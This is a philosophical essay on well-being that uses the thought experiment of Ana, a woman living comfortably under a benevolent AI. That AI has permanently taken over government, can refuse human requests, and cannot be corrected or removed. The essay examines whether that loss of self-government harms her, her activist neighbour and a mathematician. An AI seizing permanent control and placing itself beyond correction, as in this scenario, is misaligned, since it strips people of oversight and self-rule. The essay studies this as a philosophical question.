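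A later series of studies, Kneer and Haybron's *Happiness and well-being* (2024), is more encouraging for hedonists. It varied both people's states of mind and their circumstances. For every term tested, including "good life", participants' judgments depended far more on states of mind. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since circumstances can matter less than feelings and still matter. Perhaps people deny that a cheerful man is doing well only when his misfortune is catastrophic. The deceived Ana's misfortune is much smaller, because her family and health are as good as she thinks. If people judged her as they judged the characters in these studies, most would probably say that she was doing well.

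### Explaining the intuition away

Many hedonists admit that plugging in doesn't seem best for people, but think the cause of this intuition makes it unreliable. Matthew Silverstein argues that people's intuitions about welfare reflect their desires, and that they have learned to want contact with reality because wanting it usually makes them happier. Crisp, who traced the love of achievement to Stone Age hunters, explains the love of honesty similarly. People who cared about honesty were harder to deceive and understood the world better, which helped them survive.

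A hedonist could extend the story to power. People who hated being at someone else's mercy would have avoided masters who starved or beat them. Their descendants might feel uneasy about any ruler they couldn't remove, even one that would never hurt them, much as people fear spiders they know are harmless.

Lin replies that Silverstein's account of desire wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. Pleasure could shape everything people come to want without being the only thing good for them. Evolution favoured many human values because they helped people have children, but nobody concludes that having children is the only thing good for anyone.

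Bramble asks which intuitions would survive this kind of explanation. Hedonists themselves rely on the intuition that pleasure is good, and evolution may explain that too, since animals that enjoyed eating would have eaten more. He also finds it obvious that plugging in wouldn't be best, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. If he doesn't want it for its own sake, Silverstein's explanation doesn't fit him.

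Bramble is a hedonist, so he has to explain his intuition differently. He suggests that the machine couldn't supply all the pleasures of love and friendship, because simulated people would lack the subtle speech and gestures of real ones. This was easier to believe in 2016 than it is now, and it conflicts with Nozick's stipulation that the machine would work perfectly. Even if Bramble is right, Ana can still have these pleasures, because her friends are human.

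These replies show that explaining where an intuition came from doesn't by itself refute it. But the explanation weakens the intuition about power more than the one about honesty. It makes sense to fear a ruler who can't be removed because of what he might do, and Ana's AI will never do those things. Anyone who still thinks its power is bad for her has to check that their judgment doesn't come from this fear.

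### What a survey can settle

Even a perfectly representative survey couldn't establish what is good for people. Buscicchi remarks that most people value money, but that this doesn't make it a mistake not to value it. Widespread agreement is at most evidence that reality is good for people, if that best explains why so many of them care about it. The experiments weaken this argument by supplying other explanations, such as bias and worry about family, but they don't show that the people who chose reality were wrong.

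Hawkins describes a more basic difficulty for surveys about plugging in. Researchers need to know which answers are about the participants' own welfare, but they can't reliably tell without already having a theory of welfare. Asking directly about principles doesn't help much. Weijers has found that people confidently say whether an event they never experience can make their lives go worse, then often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their backs.

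Surveys are more useful for checking claims about what everyone finds obvious. Nozick's argument seemed decisive partly because philosophers assumed that hardly anyone would choose the machine, but in surveys up to 29 per cent of participants did. The belief that nobody could live well under a ruler like Ana's may also be mistaken. A good way to test it would be to describe Ana's week in detail, tell participants that the AI will never harm her, and ask how well her life is going for her. The possible answers should include that a woman with the same week in a human-run world is no better off.

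## Do hopes for humanity's future count toward one's own welfare?

Anyone who thinks Ana would be better off living the same week in a human-run world has to explain why who governs matters to her welfare if her days would be the same. Desire theorists point to her wish for humanity to govern itself, which accounted for 12 of the 26 points she lost in the earlier sum. But people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with how well their own lives go.

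### The stranger on the train

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sorry for the man and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the man recovers without Parfit finding out. If people benefit whenever they get what they want, the recovery has made Parfit's life better. Parfit thought this implausible. Griffin later set a similar meeting on a train, and many philosophers now picture it there.

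Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, adds odder wishes, such as wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime or Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. Griffin mentions Leonardo da Vinci, who wanted people to fly. It is hard to believe that the Wright brothers improved Leonardo's life almost four centuries after he died. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, points out that the problem affects any theory on which satisfied attitudes are an important part of wellbeing. That would include value-fulfilment theory, unless its defenders follow Raibley in counting only what people help to bring about.

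These wishes needn't be silly. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, contrasts wanting exactly 92 friends, which is pointless but does concern one's own life, with wanting the war in Ukraine to end. Peace in Ukraine is worth wanting, but it doesn't seem to make a distant well-wisher better off. Ana's wish for human self-government could be of this kind, in which case her own life would be no worse if it went unfulfilled. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Ana lives under the AI, whereas the well-wisher doesn't live in the war zone.

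### Which wishes are about Ana?

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed that a person's desire counts only if it logically could not be fulfilled unless she existed at the time. The stranger could recover after Parfit's death, so Parfit's wish doesn't count. Humanity could govern itself even if Ana had never been born, so her wish doesn't count either. A wish to vote would count, because nobody can vote without existing.

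Barrett objects that this limit admits too many desires. Nobody can do her duty without existing, so doing it would benefit anyone who wants to, even when it requires a terrible sacrifice. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, objects that the limit also excludes too many. If a fan's strongest desire tonight is for her team to win, and it does, the evening has surely gone well for her in at least that respect. She doesn't have to play in the match to benefit from the result, and by the same reasoning Ana wouldn't have to sit in parliament to benefit from human self-government.

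Sumner suggests an awareness requirement, like the one in the stricter rule discussed earlier. Under this requirement, Parfit doesn't benefit because he never hears about the stranger. If the requirement also applies to failed desires, the failure of Ana's wish harms her only when she isn't deceived. Lukas thinks adding the requirement removes the main attraction of desire theories, since they could no longer explain what is wrong with the deceived businessman's life.

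Awareness doesn't solve the original problem anyway. Barrett changes the story so that Parfit keeps hoping for years and then learns of the recovery. Parfit would be delighted, and the delight would be good for him, but it is still hard to see how the recovery itself benefits him. Similarly, Ana's knowledge makes her worry for three hours a week, but that doesn't show that the fact she worries about is also bad for her.

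Parfit's solution is to count only desires about one's own life. Lukas replies that a desire can be slightly reworded to meet this restriction. Parfit could want to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire is about his own life, but its fulfilment seems no more relevant to his welfare than that of the original desire.

In Ana's case, the change of wording may describe a real difference. Suppose she learns that the AI will permanently return power to humans the day after she dies. If she cares only about humanity, she gets nearly everything she hoped for. If she still feels that she has missed something, part of her wish was to belong to a people that governs itself during her own lifetime. Parfit could count that desire because it is about her own life.

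Barrett's solution is to ask for whose sake a person wants something. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and she could reasonably complain if it was for his own. He wants the same thing just as strongly in both cases. Barrett concludes that a desire has a target, the person for whose sake it is held, as well as an object and a strength, and that only things people want for their own sake are good for them. Parfit wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake. Close relationships are different, as when a mother asks her reckless son to wear a helmet for her sake.

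Ana might want human self-government partly for her daughters, partly for humanity and partly for herself. If the part she wants for herself has a strength of 2 out of 6, the AI's rule lowers her welfare by 4 points instead of 12. But she may have no idea how to divide the wish. Barrett thinks the difference between wanting something for oneself and wanting it for others is probably a basic psychological fact that needs no further explanation, but this doesn't give Ana a way to measure each part.

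### Wishes and projects

Griffin thought his wish for his children to prosper differed from his wish for the stranger's success because his children's prosperity was one of the central aims of his life. T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example. Most people gain nothing if a distant star turns out to have the chemical composition they hoped for, but an astronomer might if she has spent her life on a theory that depends on it.

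Portmore, in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, uses "achievementists" for philosophers, including Scanlon and Simon Keller, who think achieving one's goals contributes to welfare. Most of them think other things, such as pleasure, contribute too. On this view, the activist in Ana's choir is like the astronomer. Ana has voted and signed petitions but never made self-government one of her main aims, so she is more like someone who hopes the star contains iron.

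Lukas doubts that the difference between wishes and aims matters so much. Aims can't just be stronger wishes, because he very strongly wants the Earth to stay in its orbit and this isn't one of his aims. An aim must be something a person tries to bring about. He therefore imagines that Parfit makes the stranger's recovery his aim, encourages the stranger and starts training as a doctor to help, but soon chokes to death. Years later, the stranger is depressed and has stopped caring whether he lives. He remembers Parfit's kind words, starts taking his medicine and recovers. Lukas can't see why this recovery should benefit Parfit if the one in the original example didn't.

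An achievementist can answer that this time Parfit acted and succeeded. That seems a good answer, but it makes the benefit depend on his achievement and not just on getting what he wanted. A desire theorist who accepts it is much closer to an objective list theory that includes achievement.

Lukas himself would rather have no limit. He accepts that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit, but only negligibly. People have an enormous number of desires over a lifetime, and most of the strongest concern their own bodies, work, families and friends. Fulfilling one mild wish about a stranger adds so little to someone's welfare that people mistake it for nothing.

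This explains the stranger's case better than Ana's, since her wish for human self-government isn't mild. If Lukas is right, the stronger a wish is, the more plausible it should be that it affects someone's welfare. But imagine a man who follows the war in Ukraine every day and wants it to end more than he wants a promotion. He will be overjoyed when the war ends. Leaving his joy aside, it is doubtful that peace will have done more for him than the promotion would have.

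| What counts | Stranger's recovery | Ana's wish for human self-government | The activist's life's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what couldn't happen without the person (Overvold) | No | No, but a wish to take part would | Her own part in it, but not human rule itself |
| Only what the person knows about (Sumner) | No | Yes, unless the AI deceives her | Yes, unless the AI deceives her |
| Only desires about one's own life (Parfit) | No | Only as a wish to belong to a self-governing people | Yes, as a wish for her work to succeed |
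| Only what one wants for one's own sake (Barrett) | No | In part | In part, and probably in large part |
| Only personal aims (Scanlon, Keller, Portmore) | No | No | Yes |
| Everything (Lukas) | Yes, very slightly | Yes | Yes, and a great deal |

### Giving things up for a cause

Overvold had another reason to want a limit. He describes a father whose greatest wish is to send his four sons to an expensive college. The man's only asset is his life insurance, so after careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and live happily. The father has plainly sacrificed himself. But if the best life for a fully informed person is the one he most wants, the father chose the best life available to him and so sacrificed nothing.

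A person sacrifices herself only if she knowingly and freely does something that is worse for her than an alternative. If acting freely means doing what she most wants, and what she most wants when she knows the facts is best for her, then self-sacrifice is impossible. Several desire theorists, including Richard Brandt, accepted this objection and agreed that some desires must not count toward a person's welfare.

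Heathwood thinks they gave in too easily. Desire theorists can compare the father's possible lives by adding up the desires he would have and fulfil in each, rather than by asking which life he prefers. If he lived, he would sometimes feel guilty about the college fees, but he would also have decades of fulfilled desires. The longer life could therefore be much better for him even though he prefers the shorter one, so he can still sacrifice himself even if every desire counts.

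Heathwood treats smaller sacrifices in the same way. Suppose Alice spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen when she could have gone dancing. Her choice to stay doesn't show that she gets more of what she wants there, because the comparison must count the desires she would have had at the disco, including new ones to hear the next song or keep dancing with her partner. If those desires would have been strong and fulfilled, dancing would have been better for her.

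Suppose Ana would exchange her life for the payroll clerk's, including his money worries, if that would put humans back in charge. The global desire theory ranks lives by her preferences, so it implies that the clerk's life is better for her. But she might be like the father, willing to accept a worse life for the sake of something she cares about. Her willingness to give up so much for human self-government would show how much she values it, but not that it would make her better off.

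### If there were no one after us

Human self-government might also affect Ana's welfare indirectly. Even if her hopes for humanity don't count in themselves, the other things in her life might be worth less without the future she hoped for.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures he published the next year in *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means that other people will go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan, but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks that few people would be indifferent to this, and that many would see less point in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might stop looking for a cure, since finding one could take decades and it would help patients only for a short time.

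The asteroid would also kill everyone's children and friends, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for twenty-five years. Nobody need die early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. James's characters lose interest even in music, food and sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He expects they would still care about close friends and relief from severe pain.

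If Scheffler is right, most people depend more than they realise on strangers who don't yet exist. Everyone alive today will die, and hardly anyone regards that as a reason to stop working, but the same deaths would seem a catastrophe if no one new were born. Scheffler considers the objection that the last generation would only be worried about having nobody to look after them in old age. He replies that they would still despair if well-programmed robots could care for them.

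Scheffler's conjecture is about what people would think if they knew humanity was ending, and he admits that they could be mistaken. It seems right that cancer research would lose most of its point. He is less sure about a historian planning to study Bulgarian military history. She might lose heart even though her work was as valuable as ever, or she might learn from her reaction that its value had always depended on its place in a continuing human story. If it did, a false belief that humanity would survive couldn't restore that value. Scheffler thinks that people who knew humanity was ending wouldn't expect a drug that made them forget this to make their work worthwhile again.

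Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that both scenarios might leave plenty of value and meaning. People who gave up on distant goals could put more into friendship, music and looking after one another, and might live about as well as before. They would still have every reason to mourn the end of humanity, but mourning something doesn't always mean it has made one's own life worse.

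The philosopher Mark Johnston objects in Boston Review that Scheffler's picture resembles a Ponzi scheme. Humanity will certainly end one day, so if each generation's activities get their value from the next, the last generation's activities will have none, and neither will those of any generation before it, including ours. Scheffler recalls the nine-year-old in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding, and suggests that people ignore the distant end of humanity because they can't properly grasp billions of years. Johnston's objection is strongest against the claim that activities have no value without successors. If successors merely add to their value, the last generation's lives could be worse than ours without being worthless.

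### Survival without self-direction

In James's novel, an authoritarian government promises people "freedom from fear, freedom from want, freedom from boredom", but struggles to keep the last promise. Ana's AI offers much the same and keeps its promises better. But Ana has daughters who can have children of their own, which removes most of what made the infertile world bleak.

Most of the activities in Scheffler's examples depend on people surviving, but few depend on people being in charge. Someone may read the shipyard history in a hundred years, and the choir can teach its songs to children who aren't yet born. He also thinks that people want a personal connection to the future, so that it seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. Ana's daughters and friends give her that connection whoever makes the laws. The clearest exception is political work. Scheffler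 includes activism and the reform of institutions among the activities that need a long future, and the AI's rule makes those as hopeless as the end of humanity would.

In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether people need future humans, or only future beings who share their values. He thinks human survival matters to people even though their descendants' values will change in ways they can't predict and wouldn't always welcome. If people can accept that much change, they may not need their descendants to control it.

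Other passages in Scheffler are less favourable to the AI. He writes that valuing something involves claiming the authority to judge how the future should unfold, and he calls humanity "an ongoing historical project". Projects usually have someone directing them. Ana can still judge that people ought to settle other planets, but neither she nor anyone she persuades can make it happen. However, no human has ever directed humanity as a whole. For much of history, many people believed that God did, and they still built cathedrals that they wouldn't live to see finished.

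Niko Kolodny suggested a choice to Scheffler that can be adapted to compare the two losses. In Kolodny's version, a person can die early and have humanity survive, or live to old age and have humanity perish when she does. Many people would probably choose to die early. In the adapted version, if she lives to old age, humanity survives in comfort but an AI like Ana's takes permanent control on the day she dies. Fewer people would probably give up ten years of life to prevent that. Nobody appears to have tested this, and anyone who did give up the years might be making a sacrifice, as the father was. But if this guess is right, most people need humanity to survive much more than they need it to direct itself.

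### A preference and a life's work

The activist is one of the people who need both. On the figures used earlier, if every desire counts, she loses 18 points from the AI's takeover and Ana loses 12. If only personal aims count, the activist still loses 18 but Ana loses nothing.

Achievementists disagree about what makes an aim matter more. Keller thinks an achievement adds more to a person's welfare if she has put more effort into it. Portmore thinks it adds more if she has given up more for it, because success redeems her earlier sacrifices and this is good for her in itself. Suppose the activist turned down a career in law and missed most of her brother's visits, while a fellow campaigner worked just as hard but loved every meeting and gave up nothing. According to Portmore, the activist had more to gain from success. The AI has taken away any chance that her sacrifices will be redeemed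 in the way she intended.

Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, also examines how later events can redeem sacrifices that people make for long-term goals, and notes that some philosophers deny that the overall structure of a life affects its value. They would say that later events can't change how good or bad the years of campaigning were for the activist. This is easier to accept about the evenings she enjoyed than about the career she gave up. It also seems right about some of her successes. If she helped to win a fairer voting system that lasted ten years, the AI didn't undo that achievement by ending the system.

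Lukas retells a story by the philosopher Joel Feinberg about Judy, who spends thirty years building an institution devoted to her ideals. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. Many people think her life went worse than she knew. They should presumably say the same about the activist if the AI took over a month before she died and hid the fact. If it took over a month after she died, Lukas would still count the failure of her hopes against her life, but philosophers who count only what happens while a person still has the desire would not. It is odd for their verdict to depend on a difference of two months when her work ended the same way in both cases.

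## Can people achieve anything when AI does every task better?

The activist lost her life's work because the AI made her goal impossible. Ana's neighbour Marek, a mathematician, can still prove theorems, but he complains that the AI could prove any of them faster.

Mathematicians have begun to find out what it is like when AI does their work better. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and said the company's AI "far outpaced me near the finish line". A month earlier, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

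Suppose Marek spends five years proving a theorem that the AI could prove in an hour. A hedonist would judge those years only by how they felt. But anyone who thinks achievement is good for people has to decide whether the AI's ability makes Marek's achievement worth less. The answer depends on whether the value of an achievement comes from the work or from the result.

### Five hard years

Bradford (2016), summarising her book *Achievement* (2015) in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product needn't be worth anything. Paula Radcliffe's record marathon was a great achievement, although crossing a finishing line has no value in itself. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

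*Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) says that Bradford measures difficulty purely by effort. Holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is hard even though it is simple, while chatting in one's native language is easy despite its complexity. Only effort above a certain intensity counts. Otherwise, a very mild effort that went on long enough could be more difficult than an hour of extreme effort. By this measure, Marek would have achieved little if he had spent five years idly musing about the theorem. Instead, he has concentrated as hard as he can most mornings and thrown away two failed proofs.

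The achiever must also know what he is doing, which for Bradford means having enough justified true beliefs about how his actions bring about the result. An achievement can still involve luck, as the discovery of penicillin did. A friend of Zhou's seems not to meet these conditions. He asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted attempt to finish the video game Pokémon Blue as fast as possible. Although he had never tried this with the game before, he had a world record within a couple of days. The record took him little effort, and he may have had little idea how the winning run worked.

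Marek did the work himself and understands every step. Bradford's conditions for achievement don't depend on what anyone else could have done, so on her account the AI's speed doesn't diminish his achievement. She thinks achievements are valuable because people use their reason and will together in a single activity, and Marek used both as fully as he would have if computers didn't exist.

Karlan (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence* about Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan replies that being the best adds little to the value of playing well. Nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster. And if only five people played Go, all of them badly, the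 best of them would have little to be proud of.

The jet is an easy case because nobody relied on Bolt's speed for transport. People did rely on runners to carry messages until the telegraph made their speed useless to others, even though they were no slower than before. Whether Marek is more like Bolt or the messengers depends on why people wanted his theorem.

Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything, since winning took it no obvious effort. Kieval argues that its victory had the essential features of an achievement under Bradford's theory. But the achievement might have no value, because Bradford explains the value of achievement in terms of distinctively human capacities. Marek's five years are worth the same to him whether Karlan or Kieval is right.

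Effort may not be the best measure of achievement, though. Von Kriegstein points out that on Bradford's theory, winning Olympic gold may have been no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile is for an eight-year-old. Karlan discusses the philosopher Sukaina Hirji's example of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, both gifted poets. The brother has time to develop his talent and becomes famous. The sister has to fit her writing around housework, and her poems are worse. Bradford's theory seems to imply that the extra difficulty she faced partly makes up for her worse poems, but Hirji thinks it deprived her of achievements she could have had. If Hirji is right, the AI may increase human achievement in one way, by doing the housework. Many people in Ana's town can now find out how good they are at poetry or mathematics, which few of their ancestors could do.

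### Doing it the hard way

Marek could have had his theorem in an hour, so he chose to do it the hard way. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements*, a blog post about Bradford's work, gives a similar example, in which a researcher looking for a cure for cancer ignores all earlier findings and refuses all funding. She succeeds, but years later than she could have. It seems perverse to say that her obstinacy made the achievement more valuable.

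In *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), Bradford accepts that it did, but thinks the suffering of the patients who had to wait matters far more. She gives a milder answer about washing clothes with a basin and washboard. This is hard work, and so an achievement, but people usually have more valuable achievements to pursue. She adds that many people do choose needless difficulty when they have time to spare, such as baking bread or brewing beer that they could easily buy.

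The objection is much weaker in Ana's world. Anyone who needs Marek's theorem can ask the AI for it, so he can prove it the hard way without guilt about making others wait. But for the same reason, nobody else is better off when he finishes.

### When the result matters

*The Value of Achievements* (Bradford 2012) argues that the product can't explain all of an achievement's value. Bradford imagines two novelists who write equally good books. Smith struggles with ordinary writer's block, while Jones also loses his wife and his home and suffers from depression. Jones's book seems the greater achievement. The example counts against the simplest reason to discount a person's work when AI does every task better, which is that an achievement is worth exactly as much as its product.

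Hurka takes a middle position in *Games and the Good*, a debate with Tasioulas about the value of playing games. He argues that difficult activities are good in themselves but better still if they succeed in producing something good. He compares freeing a nation from oppression with winning a chess tournament that demands equally complex planning. Freeing the nation does more good for others, and Hurka thinks it is also a more valuable thing to have done, which is why people should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. Bradford is closer to this view than she may seem, since she also allows a product's value to affect the overall value of an achievement.

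Hurka says a world where everything comes at the push of a button lacks the good of producing good things "that would not otherwise exist". This is a problem for Marek even if nobody has yet asked the AI about his theorem. If other people need the theorem, one of them would soon have asked for it. If nobody needs it, he has produced something new, but it does little for anyone else. He would do better with a theorem that people turn out to value but would never have thought to ask for, though an AI that does every task better would probably have suggested that one too.

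His position changes again if the AI published a proof before he started.

| Situation | Value of the difficult work | Extra value from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI can prove the theorem | Full | Full |
| The AI could prove it in an hour, but nobody has asked | Full | Little |
| The AI has published a proof, which Marek avoids reading | Nearly full | Almost none |
| Marek copies out the AI's proof | Almost none | None |

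The published proof makes Marek's work slightly easier even if he never looks at it, because he knows that the theorem is true, whereas mathematicians working on open problems can spend years trying to prove something false. But he also has to resist looking up the answer whenever he gets stuck, which takes will too. Bradford can still count his proof as an achievement, much as she would count climbing Everest as one even though Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay got there first.

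But Marek can no longer be first, and some people care a great deal about that. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman recalls that Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to reach the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen, "without the reward of priority". Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the great prizes of life, but has come to doubt that being first matters in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people.

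The example depends on the alien's penicillin never having reached Earth. If hospitals had already been using it, Fleming's rediscovery would have saved nobody. Marek is in that position once the AI has published, so he has lost the chance to be useful even if being first is worthless.

Lederman also describes William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician who spent years calculating a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers by hand. By the 1940s, a machine could do the same work in a day. Until then, anyone who wanted the table could use his, whereas Marek's theorem is already obsolete when he finishes it.

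Marek at least understands the theorem. Lederman thinks understanding mathematics may be good in itself, even if someone or something else discovered it first. Marek could have gained much of that understanding by reading the AI's proof, but he might well have missed why the more obvious approaches fail.

### Achievement gaps

Many people achieve things through their jobs. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps", where workers can no longer achieve what they used to. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, explains that Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement at work by four things: the value of the output, how far the worker caused it, how much effort and commitment she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. They think automation can reduce all of these except voluntariness. Workers who supervise machines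 may keep a good deal of their achievement. Those who only maintain machines or follow their instructions keep less. An example is an Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route planned by an algorithm and doesn't dare to question it.

Scripter replies that less achievement in one area needn't mean less achievement overall, because automation can also lead to new tasks that are harder or more valuable than the old ones, which he calls an "achievement swap". He thinks people who take orders from machines have mainly lost autonomy, and that picking goods in a warehouse was an odd example of a threatened achievement.

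This is a good reply about today's economy, where nobody knows whether the gains will exceed the losses. It doesn't help in Ana's town, because the AI would do any new task better too. People there can take on harder projects than before, but none that others need them to do. Lederman thinks meeting other people's needs is good for the person who does it, so people lose something when nobody needs their help, though he expects other goods to more than make up for it.

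Scripter also discusses Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who argue that full automation creates a "striving gap" by taking away the chance to try, which comes before success. If Marek knows he could give the world a theorem in a morning using AI, he can't sensibly set out to do so by working for five years, and can only set out to prove it himself.

Karlan thinks the main danger is that people will stop doing some difficult things altogether. Biologists once needed skill and ingenuity to work out how proteins fold, and universities paid them because the answers were useful. If a program such as AlphaFold supplies the answers, people could still learn to predict protein structures as a game, but science departments probably wouldn't pay them to. Ana and her neighbours have the time and money to do it without a salary. It is less certain that they would want to, since Sedol had money too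 and still gave up Go.

### Mathematics as a game

Marek is now playing a game, at least by Bernard Suits's definition. *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers want the ball in the hole, but the rules forbid them to carry it there, and they accept the rules because they want to play golf. Hurka contrasts golfers with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing, since he would use the machine if he could. Before the AI existed, Marek was like the farmer, because he used the best methods he had. He now refuses a much better one because he wants to do mathematics himself, which makes him more like a golfer.

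In Suits's utopia, as New Statesman (2019) describes it, people can have anything they want immediately, including a beautiful house or complete scientific understanding. One character builds houses by carpentry even though he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concluded that playing games must be the supreme good, since it is what people would mostly do if they needed nothing else.

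Hurka isn't persuaded, and the inference does look weak. People often play cards after dinner, but this doesn't show that cards are better than dinner. Hurka holds the more modest view that good games are difficult, and that people who play a game for its own sake also love its difficulty. Loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good, like being glad that a friend is happy. Marek used to do mathematics partly for a salary and promotion. Now he does it only because he loves it, so he may have gained something from the AI.

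In his half of the debate, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. His view fits Ana's choir, who enjoy singing on Thursdays whether or not they do it well. It is less comforting to Marek because he doesn't regard the past five years as play.

Critics have long complained that a life of games would lack real stakes. In Research Outreach (2020), Deborah Vossen presents the complaint as the ants in Suits's book might make it: everything people achieved in utopia would be "existentially trivial", and once they noticed, they would have to choose "oblivion or delusion". In the deceived variant, Ana already lives with something like that delusion.

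Players often care intensely about games without believing that anything else depends on them. Hurka gives the example of Pete Rose, a baseball player notorious for how badly he wanted to win. Late in a famous game in the 1975 World Series, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards. Karlan reports that chess is more popular than ever, although computer programs have beaten the best players for more than twenty years, and that people have learned new openings from the programs.

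The evidence from chess doesn't show that millions of people could be satisfied with games for their whole lives, because most people who play it also have jobs and families that depend on them, and they play as a break from those responsibilities. Games may also be less satisfying if the AI can predict how each contest will end. Astral Codex Ten imagines a computer that tells every weightlifter exactly how much he will be able to lift after each year of training. Following the programme would still be hard, but there would be little suspense. Marek might likewise not want to hear from the AI whether he will ever find a proof.

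### Five defences against futility

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a more extreme version of the problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, the loss of paid work, from deep redundancy. He thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture that taught them to enjoy hobbies, art and conversation. Deep redundancy occurs in the post-instrumental condition, when even exercise and study become unnecessary because tiny robots can train people's muscles while they sleep and an AI can edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

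Bostrom answers with "five rings of defence", The Independent reports. First, life could be extremely pleasant. Second, it could be full of rich experiences, as people with enhanced minds came to appreciate nature or quantum physics far more deeply. Third, people could stay active simply because they found what they were doing worthwhile. Fourth, they could adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing Everest. Fifth, they could draw some purposes from their ties to other people and to traditions, which Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement.

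These ties are his best answer to redundancy, because they can make a particular person's effort necessary. If Ana's daughter wants a scarf her mother knitted, the AI can't make it. *Astral Codex Ten* gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. It describes some other ways of creating purpose as rather gimmicky, such as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to rescue from sadness. Marek might find a more natural purpose in a society of mathematicians who care about proofs that people find without help. They would want his proof because he found it himself, so the AI couldn't supply it.

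Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion rich but inconclusive. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but never explains how to weigh these goods against one another. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz defends a theory on which a meaningful life requires people to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom develops a theory on which loving and appreciating what is good can be enough, but Hammerton objects that he doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. If loving mathematics is enough, Marek and anyone else who enjoys reading proofs have lost very little. But someone who thinks a mathematician should add to mathematics will need a stronger argument than Bostrom's to change their mind.

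### What Bostrom's people can do and Ana cannot

Bostrom assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well". A reviewer quoted in the blog post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* notes that the AI in Bostrom's utopia does exactly what people ask of it, whereas Ana's AI can refuse. Her neighbours can therefore no longer achieve some things that people in Bostrom's utopia still could, and the difference is greatest in politics.

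Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the AI wouldn't rescue anyone, so that climbers could face real danger. *Astral Codex Ten* asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and begs to be saved. It suggests that deciding whether to allow zones with no way out, and settling similar questions, could give people a purpose that Bostrom barely discusses. In Ana's world, the AI decides such questions. With enough work, Marek can prove a theorem that the AI has already proved, but no amount of work would let Ana's neighbours make a law that the AI has rejected. They could debate and pass bills in a mock parliament, but that would be a game even to people who think mathematics still isn't one.

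Protecting others is a less clear case. An AI that does every task better will be the better doctor and lifeguard in both worlds. Bostrom's people could still agree to run their own lifeboats, even if a few more swimmers drowned. Lederman would probably be appalled, because he thinks it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". But Bostrom's people can also protect others without letting anyone drown, by keeping the AI under human control. If their safety depends on this, the people who do it well achieve something as important as any doctor ever has. Nobody in Ana's world can do it, because nobody there can correct or remove the AI.

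Exploration also depends on the AI's permission. Lederman looks forward to five-day journeys to Mars, which has a mountain more than twice as high as Everest. Ana's daughters could go there only if the AI allowed it, and could lead humanity in settling the planet only if the AI had already chosen to let them. Alex Fischer, a physicist who explores caves, commented on Lederman's essay that deep caves are the last places on Earth where people can be the first to see somewhere new. He expects to lose that chance too once robots improve.

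Bostrom's people could prevent this by ordering the AI to leave certain caves unmapped and certain theorems unproved, much as governments keep roads out of wilderness areas. The obstacles would be artificial, but people would have chosen them together, and Marek could discover something that nobody would otherwise have known. In Ana's world, he can ask the AI to leave him a theorem, and it may well agree, but it could still publish a proof at any time.

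## Does contentment count if the ruler shaped people's wants?

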